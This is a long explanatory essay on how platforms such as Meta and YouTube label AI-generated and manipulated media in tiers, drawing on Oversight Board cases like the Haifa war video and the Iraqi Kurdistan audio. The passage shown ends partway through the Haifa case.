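# Stronger labels for high-stakes AI-generated content, and who decides which content gets them

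## What AI labels are and the case for putting them in tiers

An AI label is a visible notice that someone used AI to make or alter a picture, video or sound recording. On social media it is usually a few words beside or on top of a post, such as "AI info" on Facebook and Instagram. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026 and found that all four let users label their own posts and also added labels automatically.

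Some platforms and laws go further and sort this content into tiers, each with its own labeling rules. Most of it gets a small notice or none. Content that seems likely to deceive people about something important gets a more prominent or more strongly worded notice.

Suppose someone uploads a realistic AI-made video during a war and presents it as live footage of a city in ruins after a bombing that never happened. Someone else sends friends a holiday greeting with an AI-made picture of a beach at sunset. Something very similar to the first case happened in June 2025, when a Facebook page posing as a news outlet posted an AI-generated video of wrecked buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa, two days into a war between Israel and Iran. The video drew more than 700,000 views, according to the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews content decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook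 and Instagram.

### How a platform finds out about AI use

A platform cannot label either post until it learns that AI was involved, and it has three main ways to find out.

The simplest is self-disclosure, the uploader's own statement that they made or altered the content with AI. Platforms differ on when they require it. Instagram requires it for photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio but not for still images, as Rijsbosch and colleagues note, so the uploader of the beach picture would not have to disclose it there. TikTok requires it for realistic-looking scenes or people, while X offers the tool without explicitly requiring its use. Self-disclosure costs a platform very little, but it relies on honesty, and someone passing off a fake bombing as live footage will not disclose that they used AI. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Labeling AI-Generated Content*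 that the people who do the most harm with AI are the least likely to admit using it.

Provenance metadata, which is information attached to a file about its origin and edits, makes labeling less dependent on the uploader's honesty. Its main form is Content Credentials, a system built on the technical standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). When an AI tool creates a file, it adds a cryptographically signed record. When someone uploads the file, the platform can check that the record is intact, that it belongs to this file and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers. If the record lists an AI generator, the platform adds a label. The record concerns only origin, and C2PA (2025) warns that the system is not a cure-all for misinformation. The system also depends on the record being present, but some AI tools attach none and users can remove it before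 posting.

Automated detection doesn't need any record. Software examines the picture or sound itself for statistical traces that AI generators leave, and estimates the probability that AI made it. Because the result is only a probability, the software can flag a real photograph or miss a fake from a new generator. YouTube began using signals of this kind in May 2026. If an uploader doesn't specify whether they used AI and YouTube's systems detect significant photorealistic AI use, the platform adds the label itself, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. Uploaders who think the label is wrong can usually change it.

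Platforms combine these methods. TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) reports that creators' own labels, detection models and Content Credentials have helped label over 1.3 billion videos. TikTok was also starting to add invisible watermarks, signals inside the content that only TikTok can read, because ordinary metadata often disappears when people edit a video elsewhere and upload it again.

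All of these systems show only whether AI was used to create or edit the content. The bombed city and the beach therefore get the same result if both files carry intact metadata.

### Prominence and wording

A platform can make a label stronger in two ways, and it is easy to run them together.

Labels differ in prominence, meaning how hard they are to miss, which depends on their position, size and timing. In May 2026 YouTube moved its label for photorealistic AI content directly below the player on long videos, and onto the picture itself on Shorts, its short vertical videos. For animated, unrealistic or slightly altered content, the label stayed in the expanded description, where viewers have to look for it. Meta may show a pop-up when a user tries to reshare a post that carries one of its manipulated-media labels, so the user sees the notice just before sharing.

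Labels also differ in wording. A process-based label, such as "AI-generated", tells viewers how the content was made. A harm-based label, such as "Manipulated", warns that the content may mislead them. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds in *Labeling AI-generated media online*. Their "AI-Generated" label stated that the post contained media generated using artificial intelligence, while their "Manipulated" label referred to media that had been "altered, manipulated, or fabricated". A company could show either label in small grey text under a post or in a banner across it.

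One kind of wording addresses whether content was made with AI, and the other addresses whether it misleads people. In their 2023 policy brief, which calls labels aimed at harm "impact-based," Wittenberg and colleagues find real content in every combination of the two. A video generated from scratch can show events that never took place. Someone can also use AI to remove strangers from the background of a family photo without misleading anybody. A person with ordinary editing software can mislead viewers without AI by splicing genuine footage so that it appears out of context, and a digital painting drawn by hand is neither AI-made nor misleading.

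The brief gives three reasons why a platform might still prefer process-based labels, which describe how content was made. Openness about origins may have value in itself. How someone made a picture is often easier to establish, and less contentious, than whether it is true. People who distrust fact-checkers may also accept a neutral statement about method more readily. However, a process-based label reveals little about whether to believe what the picture shows.

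### How Meta came to use tiers

Meta's tiers grew out of a dispute over a video made without AI. In October 2022 President Joe Biden went to vote with his adult granddaughter and, at her direction, placed an "I Voted" sticker above her chest. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip that looped the moment of contact so that Biden appeared to be touching her inappropriately, with a caption calling him a paedophile. Another user reported the post and, when Meta left it up, appealed to the Oversight Board.

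Under its 2020 policy, Meta removed manipulated video only if AI had produced the manipulation and the video showed people saying words they had not said. The Biden clip met neither condition, because it was edited without AI and misrepresented what he did rather than what he said. In February 2024, the Oversight Board therefore upheld Meta's decision to leave the post up, adding that the looping was too obvious to fool the average user. But the Board also called the policy incoherent and criticized it for focusing on how content is created instead of specifying the harms to prevent, such as interference with elections.

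The Board's rulings on whether a particular post stays up bind Meta by contract, but its policy recommendations do not. In this case it recommended that Meta extend the policy to audio, faked actions and content altered by any method, and that it define the harms at issue. It also recommended that Meta stop removing manipulated media that broke no other rule and instead add a label stating that the content "is significantly altered and could mislead". The main reason was freedom of expression, which a label restricts less than removal does. In its press release on the case, the Board also argued that labels might scale better than fact-checking, whose coverage varies by language and market, because Meta could label a manipulated video across the whole platform without waiting for a fact-checker.

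Meta responded on 5 April 2024 with *Our Approach to Labeling AI-Generated Content and Manipulated Media*, by its vice president of content policy (Bickert, 2024). From May, Meta would label video, audio and images "Made with AI" when it detected industry-standard AI signals or when uploaders disclosed AI use. From July, it would stop removing content solely under its old manipulated-video rule, but would still remove content that broke its other rules, such as those on voter interference or incitement. Meta might add "a more prominent label" to digitally created or altered content with a "particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public on a matter of importance".

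The tiers come from that last sentence, which is not quite what the Board had asked for. The Board wanted a single harm-based label on misleading media, however it was made. Meta instead labeled a far wider range of content, most of it innocent, based on how it was made, and applied the harm test only to a smaller class in a higher tier. The Oversight Board still welcomed the plan in *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*. Shortly before, YouTube had taken a comparable step by putting a more visible label on videos about sensitive topics such as health and elections, as it explains in *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*.

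Bickert reported that Meta had consulted more than 120 stakeholders in 34 countries and found strong backing for a more prominent label in high-risk cases. Meta had also surveyed over 23,000 people in 13 countries, and 82% favoured warning labels on AI-generated content that shows people saying things they never said. This figure is limited evidence for tiers, because it covers one deceptive kind of content and doesn't show what people want done with the rest.

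The lower tier had problems almost immediately because photo-retouching tools that use AI also write the industry's signals into files, so "Made with AI" appeared on pictures with only minor touch-ups. On 1 July 2024 Meta changed the wording to "AI info", and that September it announced that it would move the label into the post's menu for content only edited with AI. The upper tier now consists of two labels, High Risk and High Risk AI, and Meta's *Misinformation* policy still bases both on a high risk of deceiving the public about something important. There is still disagreement about which posts should get them. In September 2026 the Oversight Board considered a deepfake of a Scottish councillor, and its *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* records that a majority favoured High Risk AI, while a minority thought that label too restrictive and preferred AI Info.

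### The argument for tiers

Suppose a platform puts the same small "AI info" label on an AI-generated video of a bombed city and an AI-generated beach picture sent as a holiday greeting. The label is accurate on both. It hardly matters on the picture, but on the video it seems badly inadequate for people trying to find out whether their relatives are alive. A bold warning on both would suit the video but make the person who sent the greeting look like a fraud. Any single label seems to suit one post at the expense of the other.

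This intuition is hard to resist, but the pair is an easy case, chosen for contrast. Concluding from it that platforms should label content in tiers requires five premises.

1. *One label on everything made with AI tells viewers little, because most such content is harmless.* If, say, 999 of every 1,000 labelled posts were beaches and birthday cards, a viewer who met the label on a video of a bombed city would have almost no reason to be more careful than usual. Viewers may also stop noticing a label they see all day, a habit that Wittenberg and colleagues compare to "banner blindness" towards advertisements. The premise concerns deception only. Someone who simply wants to know how people make the pictures in their feed may find a uniform label perfectly informative.

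2. *Content whose deception would do serious harm can be identified in time.* Someone, or some system, has to establish that the video is artificial, that viewers are likely to take it for real, and that the subject is important enough to matter. All of this has to happen while people are still watching. In the Haifa case Meta's policy staff examined the video only after the Board had taken up the appeal, and concluded that too much time had passed for a label to be relevant or urgent.

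3. *A stronger label reduces false belief more than a plain one.* The comparison is between two labels. Evidence that labels work better than no label at all does not settle it, because the platform could have put the plain one on everything. "Stronger" also needs pinning down, since a change of wording might work where a change of position does not, or the reverse. And belief is not the same as behaviour: a viewer may doubt the bombing and share the video anyway.

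4. *Content left with a weak label or none does not gain undeserved credibility.* Warnings on some claims may raise belief in the claims that carry no warning, which researchers call the implied truth effect. The matching worry for pictures is an implied authenticity effect: once some images carry AI labels, people may take the unlabelled ones for real. Tiers add a further possibility. A viewer who knows that a High Risk label exists may read plain "AI info" as a sign that someone has checked the video and found nothing serious. Since far more content sits outside the top tier than inside it, even a small effect of this kind could outweigh the benefit on the posts that get the strong label.

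5. *Whoever assigns the tiers follows rules that others can check.* A strong label damages the credibility of the person who posted the content, and "importance" is a matter of judgement. A company or a government that can assign the label at will could use it against critics or spare its friends. Outsiders can check the assignments only if they know the criteria and can see how the platform applied them. Tiers could pass every test of effectiveness and still fail this one.

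The premises also constrain one another. Suppose the platform catches only half of the dangerous videos in time. The other half sit among the holiday pictures with a plain label or none, and the damage depends on what viewers infer from the missing warning. The platform could widen the top tier until it misses very little, but then the strong label would also appear on harmless posts and lose its meaning, like the single label it was supposed to improve on.

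## What a tier can be based on

A fake video of a bombed city and an AI-made picture of a beach differ in subject and in the harm they could do, but they may look equally real, and both may come entirely from an AI generator. A platform will put them in different tiers if it sorts content by subject, but in the same tier if it sorts by realism.

Platforms have based tiers on at least five criteria, alone or in combination: subject matter, realism, degree of AI involvement, risk of deception, and certainty that the content is synthetic.

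### The five bases

A tier based on subject matter depends only on what the content is about. A video about vaccines would go in the upper tier because it concerns health, even if everything in it were true. Uploaders could choose a topic from a list, or software could infer one from titles, captions and speech. Meta already gathers posts by topic for fact-checkers during certain elections and crises, using keyword lists from local specialists, according to the Oversight Board's *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*. Most posts call for little judgement, but some are hard to classify. A comedy sketch about a budget speech, for example, might count as finance, news or neither.

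Realism means how easily people could mistake the content for a recording of something real. In 2024 YouTube defined realistic content as anything "a viewer could easily mistake for a real person, place, scene, or event". Uploaders can judge realism themselves, and software can estimate it. It takes a moderate amount of judgement, partly because a picture can look like camera footage and still show something impossible. YouTube counts a unicorn ride through a fantastical world as unrealistic, however good the rendering. Viewers also differ in what they recognise as fake. Several people commented under the Haifa video that AI had made it. But according to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, the user who appealed to the Board complained that Meta was allowing "terrorism acts" and gave no clear sign of knowing that the footage was fake.

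A tier can be based on the degree of AI involvement, meaning how much of the content AI produced, from a colour correction to a whole scene. Cases at the extremes need almost no human judgement if the software that made the file recorded what it did. In March 2026, for example, YouTube was carrying over Content Credentials that showed AI had made an entire video. For cases in between, someone has to decide whether to measure how much AI changed or how much the change matters. YouTube and Meta both use words such as "meaningfully" and "significantly", which refer to how much the change matters, and software can't simply read that from a file.

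Basing a tier on how much of the work AI generated suits music better than basing it on realism, because a synthetic song is a real song, not an imitation of one. In October 2026, YouTube began putting an "AI" label on songs "created primarily using generative AI", such as those whose composition and vocals a model produced (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube labels AI-generated music*).

Risk of deception is how likely a post is to leave people with a false belief, usually weighted by the harm that belief could do. It depends on the whole post, including the caption, the timing and the account behind it, so the same clip can be harmless on a comedy account and dangerous on a page posing as a news outlet. Applying this basis takes more judgement than applying any of the others. Meta uses it for its High Risk labels, which only its in-house policy teams can apply, after human review.

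A tier can be based on certainty, meaning the strength of the evidence that AI made or altered the content. A platform could write "AI-generated" when it has a signed record and "may be AI-generated" when it has only a detector's estimate. Software can assign the tier when a record exists, and forensic specialists can assign it when none does. The judgement is technical, and the tier can change quickly if someone finds the original footage.

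Meta uses certainty about AI use to choose between its two upper labels. High Risk AI requires reliable indicators of AI use, while High Risk requires only reliable indicators that someone digitally created or altered the content. YouTube uses certainty to decide which labels uploaders can reverse. According to its current help page, *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, uploaders can reverse a detector's label, but not one that came from C2PA metadata, YouTube's own AI tools or a manual review.

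### YouTube's switch from subject matter to realism

YouTube has already changed its basis for more prominent labels once. From 2024, most videos that uploaders disclosed had a label only in the expanded description. YouTube promised a more prominent label on the video itself for sensitive topics "like health, news, elections, or finance". On its help page at the time, *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, YouTube listed slightly different topics, including ongoing conflicts and natural disasters but not news in general, and said only that a player label "may also appear" on such content. It justified the extra label there by the large effect that information on these topics can have on people's well-being, finances and safety.

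Uploaders in this system had to disclose content only if it was realistic, and its subject matter then determined where the label went. An animated video about cancer treatment therefore needed no label, even though health was on the list.

Before the European Parliament election of June 2024, YouTube showed its altered-or-synthetic label more than 40 million times on videos across the EU. The figure doesn't separate the label's stronger version from its weaker one, or election videos from other videos.

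YouTube's redesign of May 2026 ended this arrangement by basing the prominent label on realism instead of topic. The label now goes on all photorealistic content that someone has meaningfully altered or generated with AI. Other AI content keeps the less visible notice, so there are still two tiers, although YouTube calls this a "single label format".

Three examples on both the old and new help pages show the difference. Uploaders have to disclose a realistic tornado moving towards a real city, extra AI footage of a surfer in a promotional video about Maui, and an invented tennis match between two real professionals. Under the old topic list, the tornado qualified for the player label as a natural disaster, while the surfer and the tennis match would normally have been labelled only in the description. Now all three qualify for the prominent label if they look photorealistic.

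The new rule is easier to apply because nobody has to decide whether a video is about finance. But the strength of the label no longer depends on what is at stake. The surfer and tornado videos get the same notice, which is the problem tiers were meant to solve. Many videos may also fall into the upper tier. One in five videos that YouTube recommends to new Shorts users is AI-generated, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Adds Auto-Detection For AI-Generated Content*, although some of those are presumably cartoons.

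A realism tier can also affect what people make. Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos* points out that photorealistic AI music videos get the prominent label and stylized ones don't, so artists have a reason to prefer animation. This hardly matters for music videos, but it also means someone spreading bad health advice can attract less scrutiny by using a cartoon instead of a realistic fake doctor.

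When it announced the change, YouTube wrote that it had learned since 2024 what people find useful in AI disclosures, that the updates would make the process simpler and more intuitive, and that viewers would get the context they need "at a glance". Its creator liaison, Rene Ritchie, said, "If it looks real, but was made with AI, viewers will know immediately." In the announcement, YouTube gave no separate reason for dropping the topic list.

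By October 2026 the list was gone from the help page too. In November 2026 YouTube's *Elections* page still said that labels on election content appear in both the player and the description, so the election rule may still apply, though the text may just be out of date. Google's statement *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) mentions YouTube's disclosure rule and its automatic labels but no special treatment for elections. If the election rule does still apply, it affects only videos that aren't photorealistic, because photorealistic ones get the prominent label anyway.

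YouTube also narrowed the disclosure rule on its help page to cover only AI. The old rule covered realistic content altered with any editing tool, such as audio doctored to make a popular singer seem to miss a note in a live performance. An uploader who deceives viewers this way with ordinary software no longer has to disclose it. Meta made the opposite change after the Biden case. YouTube still prohibits misleading doctored content that may pose a serious risk of egregious harm, whatever tool was used, but it removes that content rather than labeling it.

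### Meta's separate treatment of edited content

Meta bases part of its lower tier on how much AI was involved. According to the Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, the "Made with AI" label on retouched photos had surprised many creators, and after Meta changed it to "AI info", a label still appeared directly beneath the user's name.

In September 2024, Meta moved that label into the menu on posts edited with AI, but kept it visible on images generated entirely by AI. Meta wanted the labels to "better reflect the extent of AI used", as MediaPost's *Meta To Make Labels For Content Edited, Modified By AI Tools Less Prominent* reports. Meta still described this distinction on its help page in April 2026.

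The change addresses the photographers' complaint with little effort, since Meta's systems can often read from the file whether AI created the image or only modified it. MediaPost objected that less prominent labels on edited media might mislead users, especially as AI editing becomes more convincing. Some later cases support that objection. In March 2026, people shared a picture of an enormous blaze near Erbil airport in Iraq after Iranian strikes. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick (2026), in *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war*, report that the original showed the same scene with a far smaller fire. That January, someone used AI to enhance a grainy video frame of federal agents shooting Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. Pretti was holding a phone, but some people who saw the enhanced picture mistook it for a weapon.

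If Meta's systems classified these two images as edited, the notice would go in the menu, while a wholly generated image of a beach at sunset would keep its label on the post. The degree of AI involvement is a poor guide to how far a picture departs from what happened.

Meta's ad rules have combined this basis with realism. Under the 2025 version, described by Pavón (2025) in *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta's Ads Products*, an ad significantly edited with Meta's own AI tools got a label either in its menu or beside the word "Sponsored". If the tools added a photorealistic person, the label always went beside "Sponsored". Ads with neither kind of change got no label. In June 2026 Meta began placing AI info labels in a new "About this ad" section of the menu, and Pavón mentions no separate treatment for photorealistic people in the update.

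### Five hard examples

The differences between the bases show up best on posts where they conflict. The answers depend on details, so suppose the following:

- **A fake tornado.** Someone generates a photorealistic video of a tornado heading for a real city and presents it as live. The uploader discloses nothing, the file has no metadata, and the platform has only a detector's uncertain estimate.
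- **A medical cartoon.** An AI-generated talking beetroot tells viewers to replace their blood pressure pills with juice. The creator used the platform's own AI tool, so its origin is certain.
- **A satirical clip.** A comedy account posts a photorealistic AI video of a finance minister solemnly announcing a tax on umbrellas, and discloses that it used AI.
- **A sharpened war photograph.** This one is real. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick describe a widely shared image of a US pilot kneeling before a local man in Kuwait after parachuting from his jet. The pilot seems to have four fingers on each hand, and the file contains Google's invisible AI watermark. But a video of the same scene and a blurry earlier copy of the photo indicate that the event happened.
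- **Genuine footage with false sound.** This one is real too. In March 2025, after the arrest of the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte, a Facebook user posted footage of a protest in Serbia with added chants of "Duterte" and the caption "Netherland", as if his supporters were marching there. Nothing in the Oversight Board's account of the video points to AI.

In the table, "strong" means that a tier built on that basis alone would give the post the stronger label.

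| Example | Subject matter | Realism | Degree of AI involvement | Risk of deception | Certainty that it is synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake tornado | Strong: natural disaster | Strong | Strong: fully generated | Strong | Weak: only a detector's estimate |
| Medical cartoon | Strong: health | Weak | Strong: fully generated | Depends on whether false advice counts | Strong: platform's own tool |
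| Satirical clip | Strong: finance | Strong | Strong: fully generated | Weak in its original setting | Strong: uploader disclosed it |
| Sharpened war photograph | Strong: conflict | Strong | Weak: AI only edited it | Weak: the event is real | Strong: AI watermark |
| Footage with false sound | Strong: news | Strong | None known | Strong | Weak: altered, but no sign of AI |

The fake tornado video looks like the easiest case, and only a tier based on certainty that AI made the content would mislabel it. This failure is serious because metadata is easy to avoid, so such a tier would tend to give honest uploaders the strong label and liars the weak one. Certainty is better used to limit what the label claims. If weather services confirm that no such tornado exists, a platform can warn viewers of that even if it isn't sure AI made the video.

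The cartoon is plainly unrealistic, but its subject is medical, and a viewer who knows the beetroot isn't real may still stop taking their pills. The Deccan Chronicle describes animated foods making similar health claims, and quotes a 24-year-old in Mumbai who became exhausted and dehydrated after following detox advice from animated videos. Whether the cartoon's risk of deception is high depends on whether only realistic fakes count as deception or false medical claims do too. Meta's manipulated-media rule covers only photorealistic images and video and realistic-sounding audio, so it would not apply to this video if its voice is obviously a cartoon's. If false medical claims also count, the cartoon would rank as a higher risk than most photorealistic videos.

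An AI label wouldn't address the cartoon's health claim, because a viewer who knows that AI drew the beetroot still doesn't know whether the claim about blood pressure is true. Rules about the claim itself fit better. Meta, for example, removes promotion of harmful miracle cures that are likely to contribute to serious injury, regardless of how the post was made. The cartoon is therefore a weaker objection to realism tiers, provided that other rules actually cover it.

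Satire can be realistic without being likely to deceive. YouTube's current rule covers AI content that makes a real person appear to say something they didn't say, and the help page lists no exemption for jokes, so the umbrella tax clip would get the prominent label. This seems fine if the label is a neutral note about AI, because the joke still works and viewers who missed the account's name get some help. A high-risk label would be much harder to defend, and Meta itself gives humour and satire as examples of harmless falsehood. But that assessment holds only in the clip's original setting. If someone cuts the clip down and posts it on a fake news page the night before a budget, the risk of deception rises sharply, even though the picture, the subject and the amount of AI stay the same.

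A strong label on the war photograph could mislead people, even though subject matter, realism and certainty are all reasons to use one. Many viewers would take a bold AI warning to mean that nobody shot down the plane. The degree of AI involvement is a better basis for choosing the label here. YouTube's rules would also exempt the picture if it appeared in a video, because they count sharpening and upscaling as minor edits. But YouTube defines minor edits as ones that don't mislead viewers about what actually happened, and the enhanced picture of Alex Pretti shows that similar edits can mislead them, so a rule that lists editing techniques will sometimes conflict with a rule about their effects.

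The protest footage is the worst case for any tier based on whether AI was used. Every frame came from a camera, and ordinary software was enough to add the chants and the caption. The Oversight Board still found that Meta should have applied its High Risk label because the footage was photorealistic, the added sound and text were digital alterations, and the post could deceive people about a significant political issue while similar videos were spreading. YouTube's old disclosure rule covered altered footage of a real event, whatever the tool, but its current rule would cover this video only if AI had made the chants.

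Labelling by subject matter gives all five posts the strong label, partly because they are hard cases chosen from topics people care about. It would still separate them from the beach at sunset. Labelling by realism excludes only the cartoon. Risk of deception is the only basis that reliably picks out the tornado and the false protest while sparing the satire and the war photograph, as expected, since the argument for tiers is about harmful deception. The other bases are substitutes that are easier to apply, and a platform that uses one accepts a particular set of mistakes in exchange for fewer difficult judgements.

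Platforms can also base a tier on several conditions at once. Meta's High Risk labels require content to be realistic, digitally altered and at high risk of deceiving people on a matter of public importance. Each added condition excludes some harmless posts, but it can also exclude harmful ones. Public importance is the hardest condition to check because it can't be determined from the file or its metadata.

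## How Meta judges whether a matter is important enough

Meta's public rule for the High Risk labels is one sentence in its *Misinformation* policy. Meta "may" add a notice to realistic, digitally created or altered content if it creates "a particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public" and concerns "a matter of public importance". The rule covers only posts that break none of Meta's other rules, and the word "may" lets Meta leave a post unlabelled even if it meets every condition.

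The policy doesn't define "public importance." Most of what outsiders know about how Meta applies the phrase comes from its answers to the Oversight Board in disputes over individual posts. Those answers include several conditions that aren't in the public rule.

### The conditions in the rule

The content has to be realistic, so a written post claiming that a city has fallen can't get the label. Realistic content can still have visible flaws. The Oversight Board found that the Haifa video deserved a High Risk AI label even though unrealistic white birds fly through it.

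"Digitally created or altered" covers content made or edited with any software, not only AI. Meta gives cropping, shortening and added music as examples of edits that are often harmless, unlike the chants and text added to the Serbian protest footage. The condition seems to leave out unedited footage. If someone posts an untouched video of an old earthquake with the caption "happening now", only the caption is false, and Meta would have to rely on fact-checkers or its other rules.

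Meta also needs reliable indicators that someone digitally created or altered the content. It explained this requirement to the Oversight Board but left it out of the public sentence. It told the Board that it considers any source it finds credible, inside or outside the company. A news organisation or fact-checker counts if it can give a technical basis for its view, such as a detection model's result or a forensic expert's conclusion. Requiring such evidence protects people who post real footage from false accusations, but it delays the label until someone has done the analysis.

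The risk of deception has to be "particularly high", and Meta treats humour as a sign that it isn't. According to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician*, the company declined to label the video because it seemed intended for comic effect. EFCSN's *Public comment by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network on an AI-Generated Video* argues for a lower threshold, with a label whenever there is a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public and no exemption for satire. That would put labels on more fakes presented as jokes, but also on a lot of political comedy.

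The deception must also be material, another word Meta doesn't define. In law, a false statement is usually material if it could affect a reasonable person's decision. If Meta means something similar, a photo edited to change the colour of a minister's tie wouldn't qualify, however many people believed it.

In a February 2026 reply to the Oversight Board, Meta said it would add details to its internal guidance about what counts as public importance, but it did not change the public wording.

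### What the two labels say and do

The Oversight Board's *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* gives the full text of the two labels, which differ by only a few words. The High Risk label reads, "This content may have been digitally created or altered to seem real." The High Risk AI label reads, "This content was digitally created or altered with AI to seem real." Both link to more information.

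The wording depends on how certain Meta is about the content's origin, not on how much is at stake. Neither notice includes the words "high risk", so a viewer can't tell from the text that Meta considered the matter important. The Oversight Board wasn't convinced that Meta needed two versions.

Neither label leads Meta to show the post to fewer people or to stop recommending it. The main extra effect is the pop-up before resharing. At the time of the Kurdish case, Meta couldn't show it on Instagram stories or Facebook reels, and the disputed recording was in one of those formats.

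Outside the United States, Meta may demote a post that fact-checkers rate False or Altered and stop recommending it. But under Meta's rules, as the Oversight Board describes them, fact-checkers can't rate a piece of media on its authenticity once it carries one of Meta's "AI transparency labels", though they can still rate a separate false claim in the post. If the High Risk labels count as transparency labels, a post could keep its full reach because Meta gave it the stronger warning.

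Meta has recently begun to restrict reach on a different basis, which is whether creators disclose their use of AI, whatever the subject. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Facebook and Instagram will limit the reach of undisclosed realistic AI images, video and audio. Creators can restore it by disclosing the AI use or by winning a review. An undisclosed AI picture of a beach could therefore lose reach while a disclosed fake of a bombed city keeps it, with or without a High Risk label.

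### Conditions that Meta disclosed only to the Board

A post can get a High Risk label only if it is escalated to Meta's in-house policy staff, and user reports often don't lead to escalation. Six people reported the Haifa video a total of nine times, according to the Oversight Board, but Meta's automated systems never prioritised it for human review.

In the Duterte case, Meta told the Oversight Board that it uses the High Risk label sparingly, when the danger of deceiving people about something important is "especially acute" and the timing is critical. It gave the example of a post that appears so close to a critical event, such as an election, that fact-checkers and other users don't have enough time to respond. Journalists have time to investigate a fake recording of a candidate that appears a month before the vote, but if it appears the night before, many people will vote without hearing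 any correction.

Meta also considers how widely a post is spreading and how old it is. Both affect how many people a label could still help.

These conditions all make some sense as ways to ration a small team's time. But they can exclude a post that plainly meets the public rule, and someone who has read only that rule couldn't predict the exclusion. Meta's February 2026 reply to the Oversight Board made the position less clear. Meta wrote that critical events are "not the sole factor" and that its public wording already covers every situation in which it may apply a label. So a post can apparently qualify without a critical event, but Meta didn't explain what would make up for the lack of one.

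### The Iraqi Kurdistan recording

In October 2024, less than two weeks before a parliamentary election in Iraqi Kurdistan, a media outlet affiliated with the Kurdistan Democratic Party (KDP) posted a two-minute recording on Facebook. The caption described it as a conversation between Bafel and Qubad Talabani, brothers who belong to the rival Patriotic Union of Kurdistan, about "sinister plans" to rig the vote. One of the voices says their side has at least 30 guaranteed seats but must get rid of 11 others that have helped the KDP. The outlet's page had about four million followers, and the post drew about 200,000 views.

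Meta had several chances to examine the post. A user reported it on the day it appeared, and Meta closed the report automatically. A system that looks for posts likely to go viral then flagged it, but Meta closed that case too, because the "virality was not high enough" for a review. When a second user appealed, Meta left the post up because of a score from a classifier, software that sorts content into categories.

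A team that Meta had set up for the election found three other copies, with over 1.5 million combined views. Copies had appeared on the same outlet's Facebook and Instagram pages and on the KDP's own page. Meta consulted a news organisation and a Trusted Partner, one of a network of outside groups that advise it on content. They pointed to stilted dialogue, disjointed background sound and the ratings of AI detectors. Meta then put the High Risk label on the three copies. According to the Oversight Board, Meta weighed the short time before the election, the lack of Kurdish-language fact-checkers in the region, comments from users who didn't realise that the audio was manipulated, and signs that it might go viral.

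All of those reasons except perhaps the last applied equally to the copy with 200,000 views, but Meta didn't label it. Meta said it hadn't labelled every post containing the recording because some people might be sharing it to debunk or condemn it. That concern doesn't apply to the disputed post, because its caption presented the recording as real. The concern is fair in general, since a journalist who posts the clip to show that it is fake could lose credibility if a warning appears on the post.

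The Board found the explanation unconvincing and ordered Meta to label the post. It noted that the same outlet now had labelled and unlabelled copies of the recording, which was likely to confuse people more. It also thought the English voiceover might have been aimed at diplomats and election observers, so the recording could deceive people besides local voters. The Board inferred the risk from circumstances like these and didn't measure the recording's effect on votes.

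Both sides accepted that the election mattered and that time was short. They disagreed about whether "particularly high risk" describes a recording or each post that contains it. One reason to judge each post separately is that its caption and the size of its audience affect how many people it deceives. But once Meta's staff have decided that a recording is probably fake and dangerous, a label on one copy doesn't warn the people who see another. According to Meta's *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* (2025), the company has since changed its guidance so that it also labels identical copies it identifies, unless the person sharing them is clearly condemning or debunking the content.

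Some voters would also have had trouble understanding the label on the copies that had one. Meta hadn't translated it into Sorani Kurdish, the language of the recording's subtitles, even though Facebook was available in that language.

### The Duterte protest video

The video that passed off a Serbian protest as a pro-Duterte march appeared a few days after the former Philippine president's arrest in March 2025. He was facing charges of crimes against humanity at the International Criminal Court. The original post drew about 100,000 views, and the disputed post was another user's reshare of it. Several similar videos went viral. Fact-checkers rated some of them false, but they had too many posts to review and never reached the disputed post. Meta temporarily showed it lower in the feeds of users outside the United States because its systems predicted that it was misinformation, but didn't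 add a label.

Meta gave the Oversight Board three reasons. Nobody had escalated the post to its policy staff when it was new. When they examined it after the Board selected the case, it was more than two months old and not spreading widely. And when it first appeared, the Philippine midterm elections were two months away, which Meta considered enough time for fact-checkers and other users to correct it.

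The Board objected that none of this appeared in Meta's public rules. It also reached a different result using Meta's own criteria, because it considered the arrest of a former head of state a critical event in itself. The vice-president, Duterte's daughter Sara, had called the arrest a kidnapping. She was openly feuding with President Ferdinand Marcos Jr., and supporters and opponents of her father were protesting in the streets. The Board also didn't accept that fact-checkers had enough time, because they were short of staff and money and people kept posting slightly altered versions of videos they had already checked.

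The dispute was therefore about which event Meta should measure from, and the Board has the better argument. The video gave a false impression of how many people were marching for Duterte that week. Someone deciding whether to join a protest, or a politician deciding whether to back the arrest, could have acted on it within days. Measuring the time to the election makes sense only if the harm is changed votes.

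Meta's reasons also leave very little time for a post like this to qualify. The video appeared too early for the election to make it urgent, and it was too old by the time policy staff finally looked at it.

In Meta's defence, "critical event" needs a limit. Politicians are arrested and crowds gather somewhere in the world every day, and a small team can't treat each occasion as an emergency. The Board's reasoning covers a former president facing an international court during a national political crisis, but it is much less help in deciding whether a mayor's arrest qualifies.

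### The Haifa war video

Meta had already recognised the importance of the Israel-Iran war when a Facebook page posted the AI-generated video of ruined buildings on 15 June 2025. For both countries, it had activated its Crisis Policy Protocol, a procedure for taking extra measures in a crisis. It had also given the war "Trending Event" status, which groups related posts for fact-checkers.

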